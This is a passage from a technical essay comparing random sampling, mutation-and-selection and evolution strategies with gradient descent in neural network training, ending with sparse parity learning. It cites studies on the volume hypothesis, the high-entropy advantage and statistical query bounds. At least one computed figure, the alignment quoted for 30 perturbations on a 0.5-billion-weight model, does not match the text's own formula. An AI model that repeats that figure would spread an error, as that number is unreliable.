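Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume its entropy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, measured this entropy on four learning tasks with a related technique for continuous weights. The technique borrows from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of particles. It treats the weights as the particles' positions and the training loss as their energy.

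At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did as well as or better than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it faded when the width reached 1,000.

The result supports the volume hypothesis but counts against the claim about outcomes. If typical random networks do better than trained ones, training does not produce typical networks.

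*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found that networks that had generalised equally well differed in how well they retained what they had learned. The researchers took networks that had learned arithmetic with remainders and made them memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled for high entropy kept an accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75%. The difference was in their weights and did not show in their accuracy before they memorised the noisy data.

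### From 30 to 600 examples

Peleg and Hein had found that SGD performed clearly better than random sampling, while Yang and colleagues had found that it performed the same or worse. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used the Wang-Landau method to study training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, most of which are far too large for guess-and-check.

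The networks had to distinguish all ten classes of images in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. Every weight was 1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 weights, in one layer of small filters that scan the image and two ordinary layers. A deeper version had a second layer of filters, and a wider one had twice as many nodes in one of its ordinary layers.

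To save computation, the walks covered only settings that had at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-percentage-point range that included the most common value. Four or six walks ran at once on overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged settings. The longest run still took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps in each walk.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks with a method that applies gradient steps to a continuous copy of each weight but uses only the copy's sign in the network. They ran it with both full gradient descent, which uses every example at each step, and SGD.

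With 30 MNIST training images, the typical randomly sampled version of the base network that fit those images classified 28.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 300 training images, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives each training method's lead over random sampling, in percentage points, for all the networks.

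| Data and network | Gradient descent, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
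| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every lead shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, eight of the twelve leads shrank and four grew. The largest increase was for the deeper network on MNIST, where full gradient descent's lead rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. That network's accuracy varied by about five points between training runs, so the increase may be due to chance. With 600 images, the leads still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points.

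Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But gradient descent's lead in percentage points has to shrink eventually as both accuracies approach 100%, so we can compare errors instead. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, but lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent shrank only on Fashion-MNIST.

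In all six cases, the network that gradient descent produced from 300 images was more accurate than the typical random network that fit 600.

In these experiments, networks that fit the training data also became more alike as the training set grew, and their test accuracies clustered more tightly around the most common value. A random draw then almost always has an accuracy very close to that value, so a trained network that scores five or ten points higher is in a part of the space that random draws practically never reach. The claim about outcomes therefore also fails for these networks with 600 training images, even though the difference in accuracy is smaller.

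### Data size or a stricter selector

Training set size can explain only part of the disagreement between the studies. Yang and colleagues used training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples, a range that overlaps with the sizes at which Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent performed much better.

The studies also used different selectors, and this difference matches their results about as well. Two studies, one by Peleg and Hein and the other by Pakman and colleagues, accepted any network without training errors, and both found an advantage for gradient training. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low loss, Chiang and colleagues compared networks with equal loss, and Mingard and colleagues, in their main experiment, required outputs close to the target values. All three found that random sampling did about as well as SGD or better. A stricter selector excludes networks that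 only just classify their examples correctly. Chiang and colleagues observed that, even among networks with no training errors, those with lower losses generalised better.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, the trained networks had losses similar to those of random networks but were still more accurate at equal loss. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the amount of data and the strictness of the selector independently.

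The random-search view allows the measure of error as a constraint, so its defenders may use the stricter selector. But they must then fix the scale of the weights, because otherwise scaling up the weights of any ReLU network that classifies its examples correctly can make its loss arbitrarily low. Peleg and Hein's results on width show that the choice of scale can reverse a conclusion.

### Volume and simplicity

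Pakman and colleagues also question whether the volume hypothesis explains anything. Whether a network generalises well depends on the correct answers for unseen cases, which neither the network nor the training set determines. In the three-input search, for example, the functions that the coin-tossing generator favoured generalised well only if the true function was close to "copy the first input". The volume of good solutions can therefore change with the true function, even when the generator and the training data stay the same.

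They therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which does not depend on the true function. If the true function is also simple, networks that generalise well will fill much of the space of networks that fit the data. They argue that treating volume as the basic explanation is either circular or poorly defined, since it amounts to saying that randomly sampled networks that fit the data generalise well because most such networks do.

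The measurements are still useful, although this objection is convincing. The volume of good solutions on a given task shows whether the architecture's bias is strong enough for that task. In these experiments, the bias raised the accuracy of random sampling far above chance, but not to the level of gradient descent. Gradient descent's additional accuracy must come from how training changes the weights, since the sampled and trained networks had the same architecture and data.

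### How far the results extend to large models

Pakman and colleagues say they do not aim to model modern large-scale training. Their networks have at most about 150,000 weights, all binary, and were trained on at most 600 images. They also tested only three training-set sizes, too few to show whether gradient descent's advantage eventually disappears or levels off. Mingard and colleagues used up to 45,000 examples, but their experiments depend on treating the network as infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation does not apply to practical networks.

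Large models are trained on more data and have wider layers than the networks in these experiments, and the results suggest that these two differences have opposite effects on gradient descent's lead over random sampling. More data generally reduced that lead in percentage points. Greater width increased it in Peleg and Hein's experiments and weakened random sampling's advantage in those of Yang and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues found that width usually helped random sampling too, but with 600 images, gradient descent's lead was larger for the wider network than for the base network in three of four comparisons. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments which method would generalise better at the scale of a modern language model.

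The comparison is also harder to define for language models. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, but the same beginning can have many continuations, so even a well-trained model makes many errors on its training text and would fail a test of "no training errors". Researchers would have to compare it with random networks that reach the same loss, and the disagreement among the small studies shows how much the results can depend on the selection criterion.

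## From random mutation to gradient steps, and what each costs

Random sampling would take too many draws to train a language model, even if it generalised as well as gradient descent at that scale. The claim about the process therefore depends on the amount of computation as well as accuracy. Several methods fall between independent draws and gradient descent, changing the weights at random and building on the changes that help.

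### The chance of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely random starting weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, are to produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one. To count as a match, a network's predictions about the next piece of text had to differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats on average, a very small difference in KL divergence, a standard measure. They put the probability at about one in 10^(360 million). Random search would therefore need an expected 10^(360 million) guesses, a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, and a computer a million times faster would remove only six of those zeros from the search time.

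To get this figure, Scherlis and Belrose measured the region of similar networks around the trained one. They started at the trained weights, moved in a random direction, and found how far they could go before the predictions changed too much. They repeated this in many directions and used the distances, or radii, to estimate the region's volume. The volume scales with the radius raised to the power of the number of weights, so with 31 million weights, a radius that is 1% longer means a volume about 10^(134,000) times larger. Random sampling almost always misses the directions with the longest radii, so it tends to greatly underestimate the volume. They reduced this error by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they say it is still unclear how accurate the result is.

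A simple check suggests that the estimate is too low, or that the starting distribution is a very poor match for the trained weights. Filling each of the 31 million weights with 32 random bits would produce the exact trained weights about once in 10^(299 million) tries, which is a higher probability than the estimate gives for the whole region around them.

The figure also covers only networks that behave like this particular one, while a random search could stop at any network that predicts text equally well. Some of these are the same network with its nodes reordered, but a layer of 1,000 nodes has only about 10²⁵⁶⁸ orderings, which hardly changes an exponent of 360 million. For the search to succeed within 10²⁰ draws, good networks would have to fill almost 10^(360 million) times as much space as the networks the figure covers.

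The volumes are still consistent with the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network to fit its training data but do badly on other images, and the region around it was smaller than that around a normally trained network. An architecture can therefore make networks that generalize far more common than those that only fit the training data, while both remain much too rare to find by random sampling.

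### Building on partial successes

Ashby pointed out that a search takes far fewer tries when it can settle the parts of a problem one at a time. Suppose the target consists of 100 yes/no settings. Independent random draws take about 10³⁰ tries on average to find it. Now suppose we start from one random draw, which has about 50 settings wrong, then repeatedly flip a random setting and keep the flip if the number of wrong settings does not rise. When *k* settings are wrong, a flip corrects one with probability *k*/100, so the next correction takes 100/*k* flips on average. Summing these from 50 wrong settings down to one gives about 450 flips.

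The flips are as random as the draws, but they need fewer tries because the error falls with each correct setting. If the error showed only whether all 100 settings were right, there would be no way to tell which flips helped.

Wolfram trained his small systems in this way. One kind, which he calls a rule array, is a grid of black and white cells filled in row by row. Each position in the grid has one of two rules, which determines the cell's color from nearby cells in the row above. Wolfram encoded a function's input as the position of a single black cell in the top row and read the output from the position of the black cell in the bottom row. To train the array, he repeatedly switched the rule at one random position, ran the array on all the training examples, and kept the switch if the total error did not rise. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to the target function. Other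 random sequences of mutations almost always succeeded too, and they produced different arrays.

In a simpler task, the pattern in the grid had to last exactly 30 rows before dying out. One run took 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Progress came in sudden jumps, and between them the array accumulated mutations that didn't change the error.

Wolfram also tried a method that tests every possible switch and makes the best one. This extra information did not always help. The method took a slightly more direct route on the lifetime task, but on the function task it quickly got stuck at arrays that no single switch could improve. Random mutation probably avoids this because it keeps neutral changes, and several neutral changes can make a new improvement possible.

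Getting the information also took a lot of computation. An array with *n* rows and *n* columns has *n*² possible switches, and testing each one means recalculating up to *n*² cells, so one step takes about *n*⁴ operations. With *n* = 100, that is 100 million operations for each training example, compared with 10,000 for one random mutation.

### Random search and evolution over programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, compared random search in the strict sense with evolution, a form of cumulative selection, in the same space of candidates. The candidates were learning algorithms, written as short programs with one part that sets up the memory, one that makes predictions, and one that learns from each example. Random search generated every instruction at random. Evolution kept a population of programs and repeatedly picked a few, copied the best of them, usually mutated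 the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

In the easiest tests, a program had to learn a linear rule better than a standard gradient-descent method. The researchers allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of the programs. Even so, only about one random program in ten million was good enough. With the same total number of evaluations, evolution succeeded five times as often as random search.

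The gap widened as acceptable programs became rarer. When a small nonlinear network generated the data, evolution found a solution but random search did not. We would expect this from the example of the 100 settings, because random search has to get every necessary instruction right at once, while evolution can keep a program that gets some of them right. Harder tasks have more of these intermediate stages.

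Evolution produced a program with the correct weights built in when there was only one task, but when there were many tasks that each needed different weights, it produced a program that learned them by backpropagation. Blind mutation and selection had found a learning method that does not itself rely on them, as Campbell's theory would predict.

### From random perturbations to a gradient

Wolfram's procedure uses only one fact about each mutation, namely whether the error rose. An evolution strategy also uses the size of the change. Let *L*(*w*) be the loss at weights *w*. Each step of a basic evolution strategy works as follows:

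1. Draw *N* random perturbations *v*₁, …, *vN*. Each one assigns every weight an independent Gaussian number with a spread of 1.
2. Measure the loss *L*(*w* + σ*vᵢ*) for each perturbed network, where σ sets the size of the perturbations.
3. Calculate *g* = (1/(*N*σ)) × Σ *L*(*w* + σ*vᵢ*) × *vᵢ*.
4. Move the weights a short distance in the direction of −*g*.

Perturbations with a high loss count for more in the sum, so moving against *g* moves away from them.

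On average, *g* is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, *J*(*w*) = E[*L*(*w* + σ*v*)], which is the average loss of the perturbed networks around *w*. We can write *J* as a sum over every possible setting *u* of the weights, where each term is *L*(*u*) times the probability density at *u*. Only the density depends on *w*, which is the centre of the Gaussian. As *w* moves, the density at *u* changes at a rate equal to the density times (*u* − *w*)/σ². Since *u* = *w* + σ*v*, (*u* − *w*)/σ² equals *v*/σ. The gradient of *J* is therefore the average of *L*(*w* + σ*v*) × *v*/σ, which is also the average of *g*.

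For example, the network with a single weight had a squared error of 16 and a slope of −16 at *w* = 1. For simplicity, we can set σ to 0.1 and use perturbations of +1 and −1 instead of Gaussian numbers. The error is 14.44 at *w* = 1.1 and 17.64 at *w* = 0.9, so the two trials give *g* = (14.44 − 17.64)/(2 × 0.1) = −16, the same slope as calculus.

The derivation doesn't use the slope of *L*, so the method also works when *L* has no useful slope. For instance, the number of misclassified examples stays constant under most tiny changes to the weights and jumps under the others. Its smoothed version changes gradually because the share of perturbed networks beyond each jump does too.

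Even when a loss has slopes, the smoothed gradient can differ from the ordinary one. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this difference vanishes as the number of weights *d* grows, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. A perturbation of *d* weights is about σ√*d* long, and this length has to shrink for the loss to be nearly linear over the whole perturbation. If σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√*d*, the difference grows without limit even for some smooth functions.

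### Small mutations and noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that a method that only keeps or discards mutations also follows the gradient on average. Their procedure adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every weight, and keeps the new weights only if the loss does not rise.

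When the mutations are very small, only their component along the gradient affects the loss. About half point uphill, and the procedure rejects them. The rest point downhill by varying amounts. If each rejected mutation counts as zero movement, the average progress per trial is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The accepted mutations cancel out on average in every direction at right angles to the gradient, so the average path is that of gradient descent with fixed-length steps. Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a version that sometimes accepts harmful mutations, with a probability that falls as the harm increases. Its average path matches ordinary gradient descent, in which steeper slopes produce longer steps.

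They tested the result on networks that learned a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. The match is exact only in the limit of infinitely small mutations. With somewhat larger mutations, networks can still learn but follow a different path, and with very large ones they fail to learn in any practical amount of time.

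A run scatters around the average path because every accepted mutation also moves the weights sideways, and these movements add up to a random walk. We can calculate from the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues that, if the gradient stays constant, a run on a network with *N* weights typically needs about π*N* trials to move further downhill than sideways. That is 283 trials for the network with 90 weights, about 23,500 for the one with 7,489, and more than three billion for a network with a billion weights.

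### The cost of a blind direction

The same cost appears when we ask how well a random direction lines up with the gradient. Suppose a network has *d* weights, and represent a random direction by an arrow of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The squares of its *d* components add up to 1, so its component along the gradient has an average square of 1/*d*. For large *d*, this component follows a bell curve with a spread of 1/√*d*, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is

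√(2/(π*d*)).

With a billion weights, even a searcher who always takes the better of two opposite random directions lowers the loss by only about 0.000025 times as much as a gradient step of the same short length. Matching one gradient step therefore takes about 40,000 of these random steps.

This calculation assumes that the loss falls along a straight slope. Random steps are less efficient when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is a round bowl. A step of the best length in a random direction then lowers the loss in proportion to the *square* of its alignment with the gradient, which is 1/*d* on average. One gradient step of the right length reaches the bottom, while such a random step removes only about a billionth of the remaining loss. The gap is smaller in real networks because many directions hardly affect the loss, so sideways movement in them does little harm. The efficiency of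 random steps then depends mainly on how many directions strongly affect the loss.

Averaging over many perturbations improves the alignment slowly. If the loss is nearly linear over the perturbations, and we subtract the unperturbed loss from every score to reduce the noise, the estimate from *N* perturbations has an alignment of about √(*N*/(*N* + *d*)). The table applies these formulas to a network with a billion weights. An alignment of 1 means the step points exactly along the gradient.

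| Method | Evaluations of the network per step | Alignment with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 1 | 0.000025 |
| Evolution strategy with 30 perturbations | 30 | 0.00017 |
| Evolution strategy with a million perturbations | 1 million | 0.03 |
| Evolution strategy with a billion perturbations | 1 billion | 0.71 |
| Testing each weight separately | 1 billion | 1 |
| Backpropagation | equivalent of about 3 | 1 |

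Counting multiplications shows why backpropagation takes so little computation. In an ordinary layer, evaluating the network uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward calculation uses the weight in a second multiplication, which passes the error to the layer below, and a third multiplication gives the weight's slope. Together, evaluation and the backward calculation take about three times as much computation as evaluation alone, however many weights there are. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EA4LLM*, give a similar figure of two to three times, and note that gradient training typically needs three to eight times as much memory as the weights alone.

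This saving requires a network whose output changes smoothly with its weights, because the chain rule works on infinitely small changes. Wolfram found a rough counterpart for rule arrays that estimates the effect of changing each cell by working backwards from the output. It usually gave results similar to testing every change directly, with much less computation.

### Pretraining language models with evolution strategies

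Pretraining, the first and most general stage of a language model's training, is a demanding test for these methods because it starts from random weights. One obstacle is the memory and computation needed to store and apply a separate perturbation for every copy of the model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, each perturbation takes almost 17 million random numbers. Sarkar and colleagues instead multiplied one random column by one random row, which takes only 8,192 numbers and lets all the perturbed copies share most of the calculation. With large populations and billion-weight models, this made training about a hundred times faster than with a standard evolution strategy.

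The method was used to train a small language model from scratch. The model had six layers, stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, and predicted text one character at a time. Its only nonlinear operation was cutting off results too large for 8 bits. Backpropagation is hard to apply to such a network, but an evolution strategy can train it using only its scores.

The researchers varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 perturbed copies. The best model averaged 3.40 bits per byte when encoding new text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. A transformer trained by backpropagation and SGD averaged 3.58. Guessing bytes uniformly at random would take 8 bits per byte, while large language models need about one or fewer, so both models were weak. They also had different architectures and number formats, so the comparison cannot show which training method is better.

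It does show that an evolution strategy can train a language model from random weights, but doing so takes a lot of computation. In the largest run, each update used more than a million perturbed copies of the model and a batch of only 16 pieces of text. For a differentiable network, backpropagation would calculate the exact gradient on 16 pieces of text with about as much computation as 48 evaluations.

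Liu and colleagues report pretraining models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights with an evolution strategy that used only 30 perturbations per step. They ran 1,000 steps on up to 10,000 lines of text, and the loss fell steadily at every model size. For models with at least 4 billion weights, the method used less than a quarter of the memory that gradient training needs.

Their evidence consists of falling loss curves, with no scores on any language task. A model can lower its loss considerably just by learning which words are common, so the curves do not show that the models learned much. By the formula for alignment, 30 perturbations give a value of about 0.00024 for the smallest model and 0.00003 for the largest. Over the whole run, the method tried 30,000 random directions in a space of at least 500 million dimensions, and the final weights can differ from the starting weights only by a combination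 of those directions. The algorithm's description also lists the weights of a *pretrained* model as input, which is hard to reconcile with training from scratch.

Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needs large populations. They consider methods that test one direction per step unsuitable for pretraining, although others have successfully used such methods to adapt models already pretrained by gradient descent. This difference would make sense if far fewer directions matter after pretraining.

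### A limit of selection or a different process

On one reading of these results, gradient descent is what mutation and selection become when the mutations are tiny and the trials are unlimited. Blind trials could then discover everything the gradient contains, and backpropagation only finds it with much less computation.

The theorem of Whitelam and colleagues supports this reading for the networks that training produces. They argue that if the average paths are the same, the resulting networks will generalise equally well. This may explain why Chiang and colleagues' step-by-step blind methods did about as well as SGD. In wide matrix factorisation, where gradient descent succeeds but guess-and-check fails, small enough mutations from small starting weights should also succeed. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling there may come from moving gradually away from the starting point,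 which may not require calculus. But this does not support the claim about the source of success, because gradual movement is still part of the rule for changing the weights.

Cziko takes the other view, that gradient descent is a different process because its changes are directed from the start. In Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, the search moves downhill only because the test rejects uphill mutations. Gradient descent calculates the downhill direction first and usually rejects nothing, so it has no competing candidates to select from.

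This second reading is more convincing for the claim about the process. The theorem equates average paths, but a training run is a single path. With a billion weights, a blind run needs billions of trials before its downhill movement stands out from its sideways drift. Evolution strategies fall in between because they use blind trials to calculate a directed step. Directed changes are not themselves blind, though a defender of Campbell could still ask whether they owe their direction to earlier blind selection.

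The advantage of gradient descent also depends on the task, because a slope that is exact and quick to compute is useful only if it points toward a solution. In some tasks, such as learning a hidden parity, the slope contains almost no information about the answer, so gradient descent may need about as many steps as a blind search.

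## Learning hidden parities as a test of whether training searches blindly

A learner gets no credit for a partly correct guess at a hidden parity, so the claim that training searches blindly should be strongest here. Any sign that the search is directed even here is therefore strong evidence against that claim.

### A problem without partial credit

Each input in a sparse parity problem is a list of *n* random bits, written as 1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits at *k* secret positions, and the learner must find those positions from labelled examples. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. If the learner does not know *k*, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, or about 10¹⁵.

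Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. If we multiply the guessed product by the true label, bits 1 and 2 each appear twice and cancel out, leaving bit 3 times bit 4. This is 1 when the guess is right and −1 when it is wrong. Each happens on half of all inputs, just as for a guess with no correct positions. The error stays at one half until the whole set is right, whereas in the search for 100 yes/no settings every correct setting lowered it.

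Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 30 examples are almost always enough to identify the true one. If all the labels are correct, a computer can find the set quickly by solving a system of linear equations, as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out. This method fails when the labels contain random errors. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the running time of every known algorithm then grows roughly as *n* raised to some multiple of *k*. The difficulty is computational, as it is in factoring a large number.

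### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to study learners that never look at individual examples. The learner specifies a quantity that depends on an input and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over all cases, to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent largely fits this description, because each step uses approximate averages over examples.

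The model gives a lower bound for learning parities. We can split any query into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies the label by some function *g* of the input with values between −1 and 1. Only the second part depends on the secret set, and its average is the correlation between *g* and the true parity. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the squares of *g*'s correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with *g* larger than τ. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer for the second part of the query.

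One query thus eliminates at most 1/τ² sets. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 100 of the 19,600 sets, so a learner needs at least 196 queries in the worst case. For fixed tolerance and *k*, this minimum grows as *n*ᵏ and does not depend on the network's architecture.

The bound shows that every algorithm of this kind fails on some parity, but not that it fails on any particular one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes this gap. In practice, standard training fails even on one fixed parity, the product of all the bits, once there are moderately many bits. This failure need not come from poor solutions that trap the search. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines the same parity in a tree-shaped model that can represent it compactly. A theorem rules out one important class of traps in this model, but learning can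 still be very difficult from a point already halfway to the solution.

### Evolution has the same limits

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) uses this kind of theory to ask what natural selection can achieve. He starts by observing that evolution by random search alone would take exponential time. He represents an organism's behaviour as a function *r* of *n* conditions and compares it with an ideal function. The performance of *r* is the share of cases in which the two functions agree minus the share in which they disagree.

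In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants of *r*, and each is tested on a limited number of random cases. If any variants outperform *r* by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about as well replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any function in the class, from any starting point, with a population size and number of generations that grow only polynomially (as a fixed power of *n* and of the required accuracy).

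Valiant proved that simple "and" rules are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose the ideal function says yes only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold. A rule that always says yes is wrong in 7 cases out of 8. Requiring condition 4 lowers the error to half of all cases, even though condition 4 is irrelevant, and later mutations can swap it for a correct condition. Selection among wrong parities cannot make this kind of gradual progress, because they all have a performance of exactly zero. Valiant showed that parities of an arbitrary set of bits are not evolvable in any representation.

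*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) presents Vitaly Feldman's theorem that a class is evolvable in this sense if and only if a learner can learn it from correlational queries, which measure only how strongly a function correlates with the label. For squared error, the slope depends on the labels only through such correlations, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also treats noisy gradient descent as making correlational queries. With polynomial resources, mutation and selection can therefore learn any class that gradient descent on noisy averages can.

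This result strongly supports a defender of blind variation, but it concerns what can be learned rather than how learning proceeds. It treats a method that takes *n* steps as equal to one that takes *n*⁵. It also allows mutations far more elaborate than a random change to a network's weights. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) explains that the mutation procedure only has to be efficient, and that selection must supply all the feedback about the target.

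### When SGD escapes the limits

The bounds apply to averages, but SGD can use batches of a single example. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that this makes a great difference in principle. For gradient descent with batches of *m* examples and random noise of size σ added to each step, they showed that the error on new cases is at least

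1/2 − (*J*/σ) × (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4).

Here *J* is the total size of the gradients the network would accumulate if it trained on random labels. The cross-predictability *C* measures how well one function from the class predicts another on average. For the class of parities over all subsets of 50 bits, *C* is 2⁻⁵⁰. With enormous batches, the last factor is then about 1/5,800, so the error stays close to one half unless *J*/σ is in the thousands. With a batch size of *m* = 1, the factor is about 1, and the bound usually rules out nothing.

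Abbe and Sandon also proved that SGD using one example per step can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, including parities, and that it tolerates some noise. Their proof builds the starting network by hand so that the training steps carry out another algorithm, such as solving linear equations. The starting weights are in effect a learning program, and the same weights work for every function in the class.

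A method that solves linear equations is not searching at random, so the definition of SGD does not make it a blind search. But this is little evidence about ordinary training from random weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such training fails whenever random networks are, on average, almost uncorrelated with the target.

### The "stumbling in the dark" hypothesis

Ordinary networks do learn small sparse parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer networks, small transformers and even single nodes that apply a sine wave, on inputs of up to 30 bits with *k* from 2 to 4. In their main settings, with batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, SGD found the exact function within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs for at least one step size. The error usually stayed near one half for most of the run and then fell abruptly to zero.

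We would expect such a curve from a search that moves at random until it finds the answer. The researchers called this explanation "stumbling in the dark" and made four observations that do not fit it.

The time to success grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. Nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured functions that depend on only a few bits, and the chance that random weights come close to the solution shrinks exponentially with *n*. A random search over weights would therefore take time exponential in *n*, whatever the value of *k*.

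The researchers also repeated one experiment a million times, and no run finished much earlier than the typical one. Random search would have produced many runs that finished early. If each step tested one of 19,600 sets at random, the median run would take about 13,600 steps, but about 5% of runs would finish within the first 1,000, and about 50 in a million would finish on the first step.

Runs that started from the same weights but received different random batches took similar amounts of time, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. If training were a search by blind trial, the random variation in time should come from the trials, which here are the batches.

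Finally, the growth in training time became steeper as *n* increased, which would not happen with a random search over sets of *k* bits. This distinguishes SGD from blind search but does not favour SGD, because its running time was growing faster.

An experiment on width also suggests that training doesn't search blindly. Barak and colleagues found that beyond a certain width, extra nodes hardly shortened the time to success. If a network were trying many guesses in parallel, doubling its width should roughly halve that time.

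### How the gradient finds the hidden bits

Barak and colleagues traced the direction to small differences among the slopes, which we can calculate by hand in a small case. Take a single ReLU node with five inputs and all its weights equal to 1, and let the label be the product of bits 1 and 2. The loss is minus the label times the node's output, so it falls as the two become more correlated. The slope for weight *i* is then minus the average of

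label × bit *i* × (1 if the five bits add up to more than zero, otherwise 0).

For weight 1, bit 1 cancels against its copy in the label, leaving only bit 2. A single bit has a clear positive correlation with the majority of the five, so the slope is −3/16. For weight 3, nothing cancels, and the product of bits 1, 2 and 3 remains. This product has a weak negative correlation with the majority, so the slope is +1/16. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights of both secret bits and lowers the other three, even though a single ReLU node cannot compute the parity.

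In general, the slope for a secret bit depends on a correlation with a product of *k* − 1 bits, and the slope for any other bit depends on a correlation with a product of *k* + 1 bits. The researchers call the difference in size between these correlations a Fourier gap. For the majority function, the gap is roughly 1/√(*n*ᵏ⁻¹). Averaging over *B* random examples gives an error of about 1/√*B*, so detecting the gap takes about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples.

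They used this to prove that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network learns sparse parities, but the proof needs specially chosen starting weights of 1 and −1, and batches so large that the secret bits stand out after a single step. It does not cover the experiments where the same networks succeeded with small batches. The evidence for small batches is that the measured gaps were large enough, and that the largest change in any weight grew steadily while the error stayed flat.

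A simplified network shows why this progress is not visible in the error. It divides the inputs into *k* blocks with one secret bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. On average, the slope for a secret bit's weight depends on the product of the other secret bits' weights, and the slope for every irrelevant bit's weight is zero. Suppose there are three blocks of 100 bits and all weights start at 1. With infinitely small steps, each secret bit's weight *w* grows at a rate of *w*², so it equals 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t*.

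After two thirds of the time, each secret weight has tripled, but accuracy has stayed at about 50.2% because a weight between 1 and 3 can decide the sign of its block only when the other 99 bits are almost perfectly balanced. At *t* = 0.9 the weight is 10 and accuracy is about 66%, and at *t* = 0.97 accuracy is above 99%. Barak and colleagues proved that for *k* of 3 or more, the share of the time that such a network spends near chance accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks grow. This process has no randomness after the start, so a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in error does not by itself show that training succeeded by luck.

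The claim about the process is therefore false even in this setting, where it looked most plausible. But the gradient's direction helps very little. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, and ignoring constant factors, the gradient needs about 2,500 examples and 50 slopes for each, or 125,000 slopes per node. A blind search restricted to products of three bits has at most 19,600 sets to test and rejects a wrong set after two examples on average, so it takes no more computation. Its advantage comes from being given the form of the answer, information the network did not have.

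### Reaching the lower bound

In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved that a variant of gradient training called sign SGD needs only about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples, compared with about *n*ᵏ⁺¹ in Barak and colleagues' theorem. For *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, that is 2,500 examples instead of 6.25 million, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Each example provides *n* slopes per node, so the total is about *n*ᵏ queries, which matches the theoretical lower bound.

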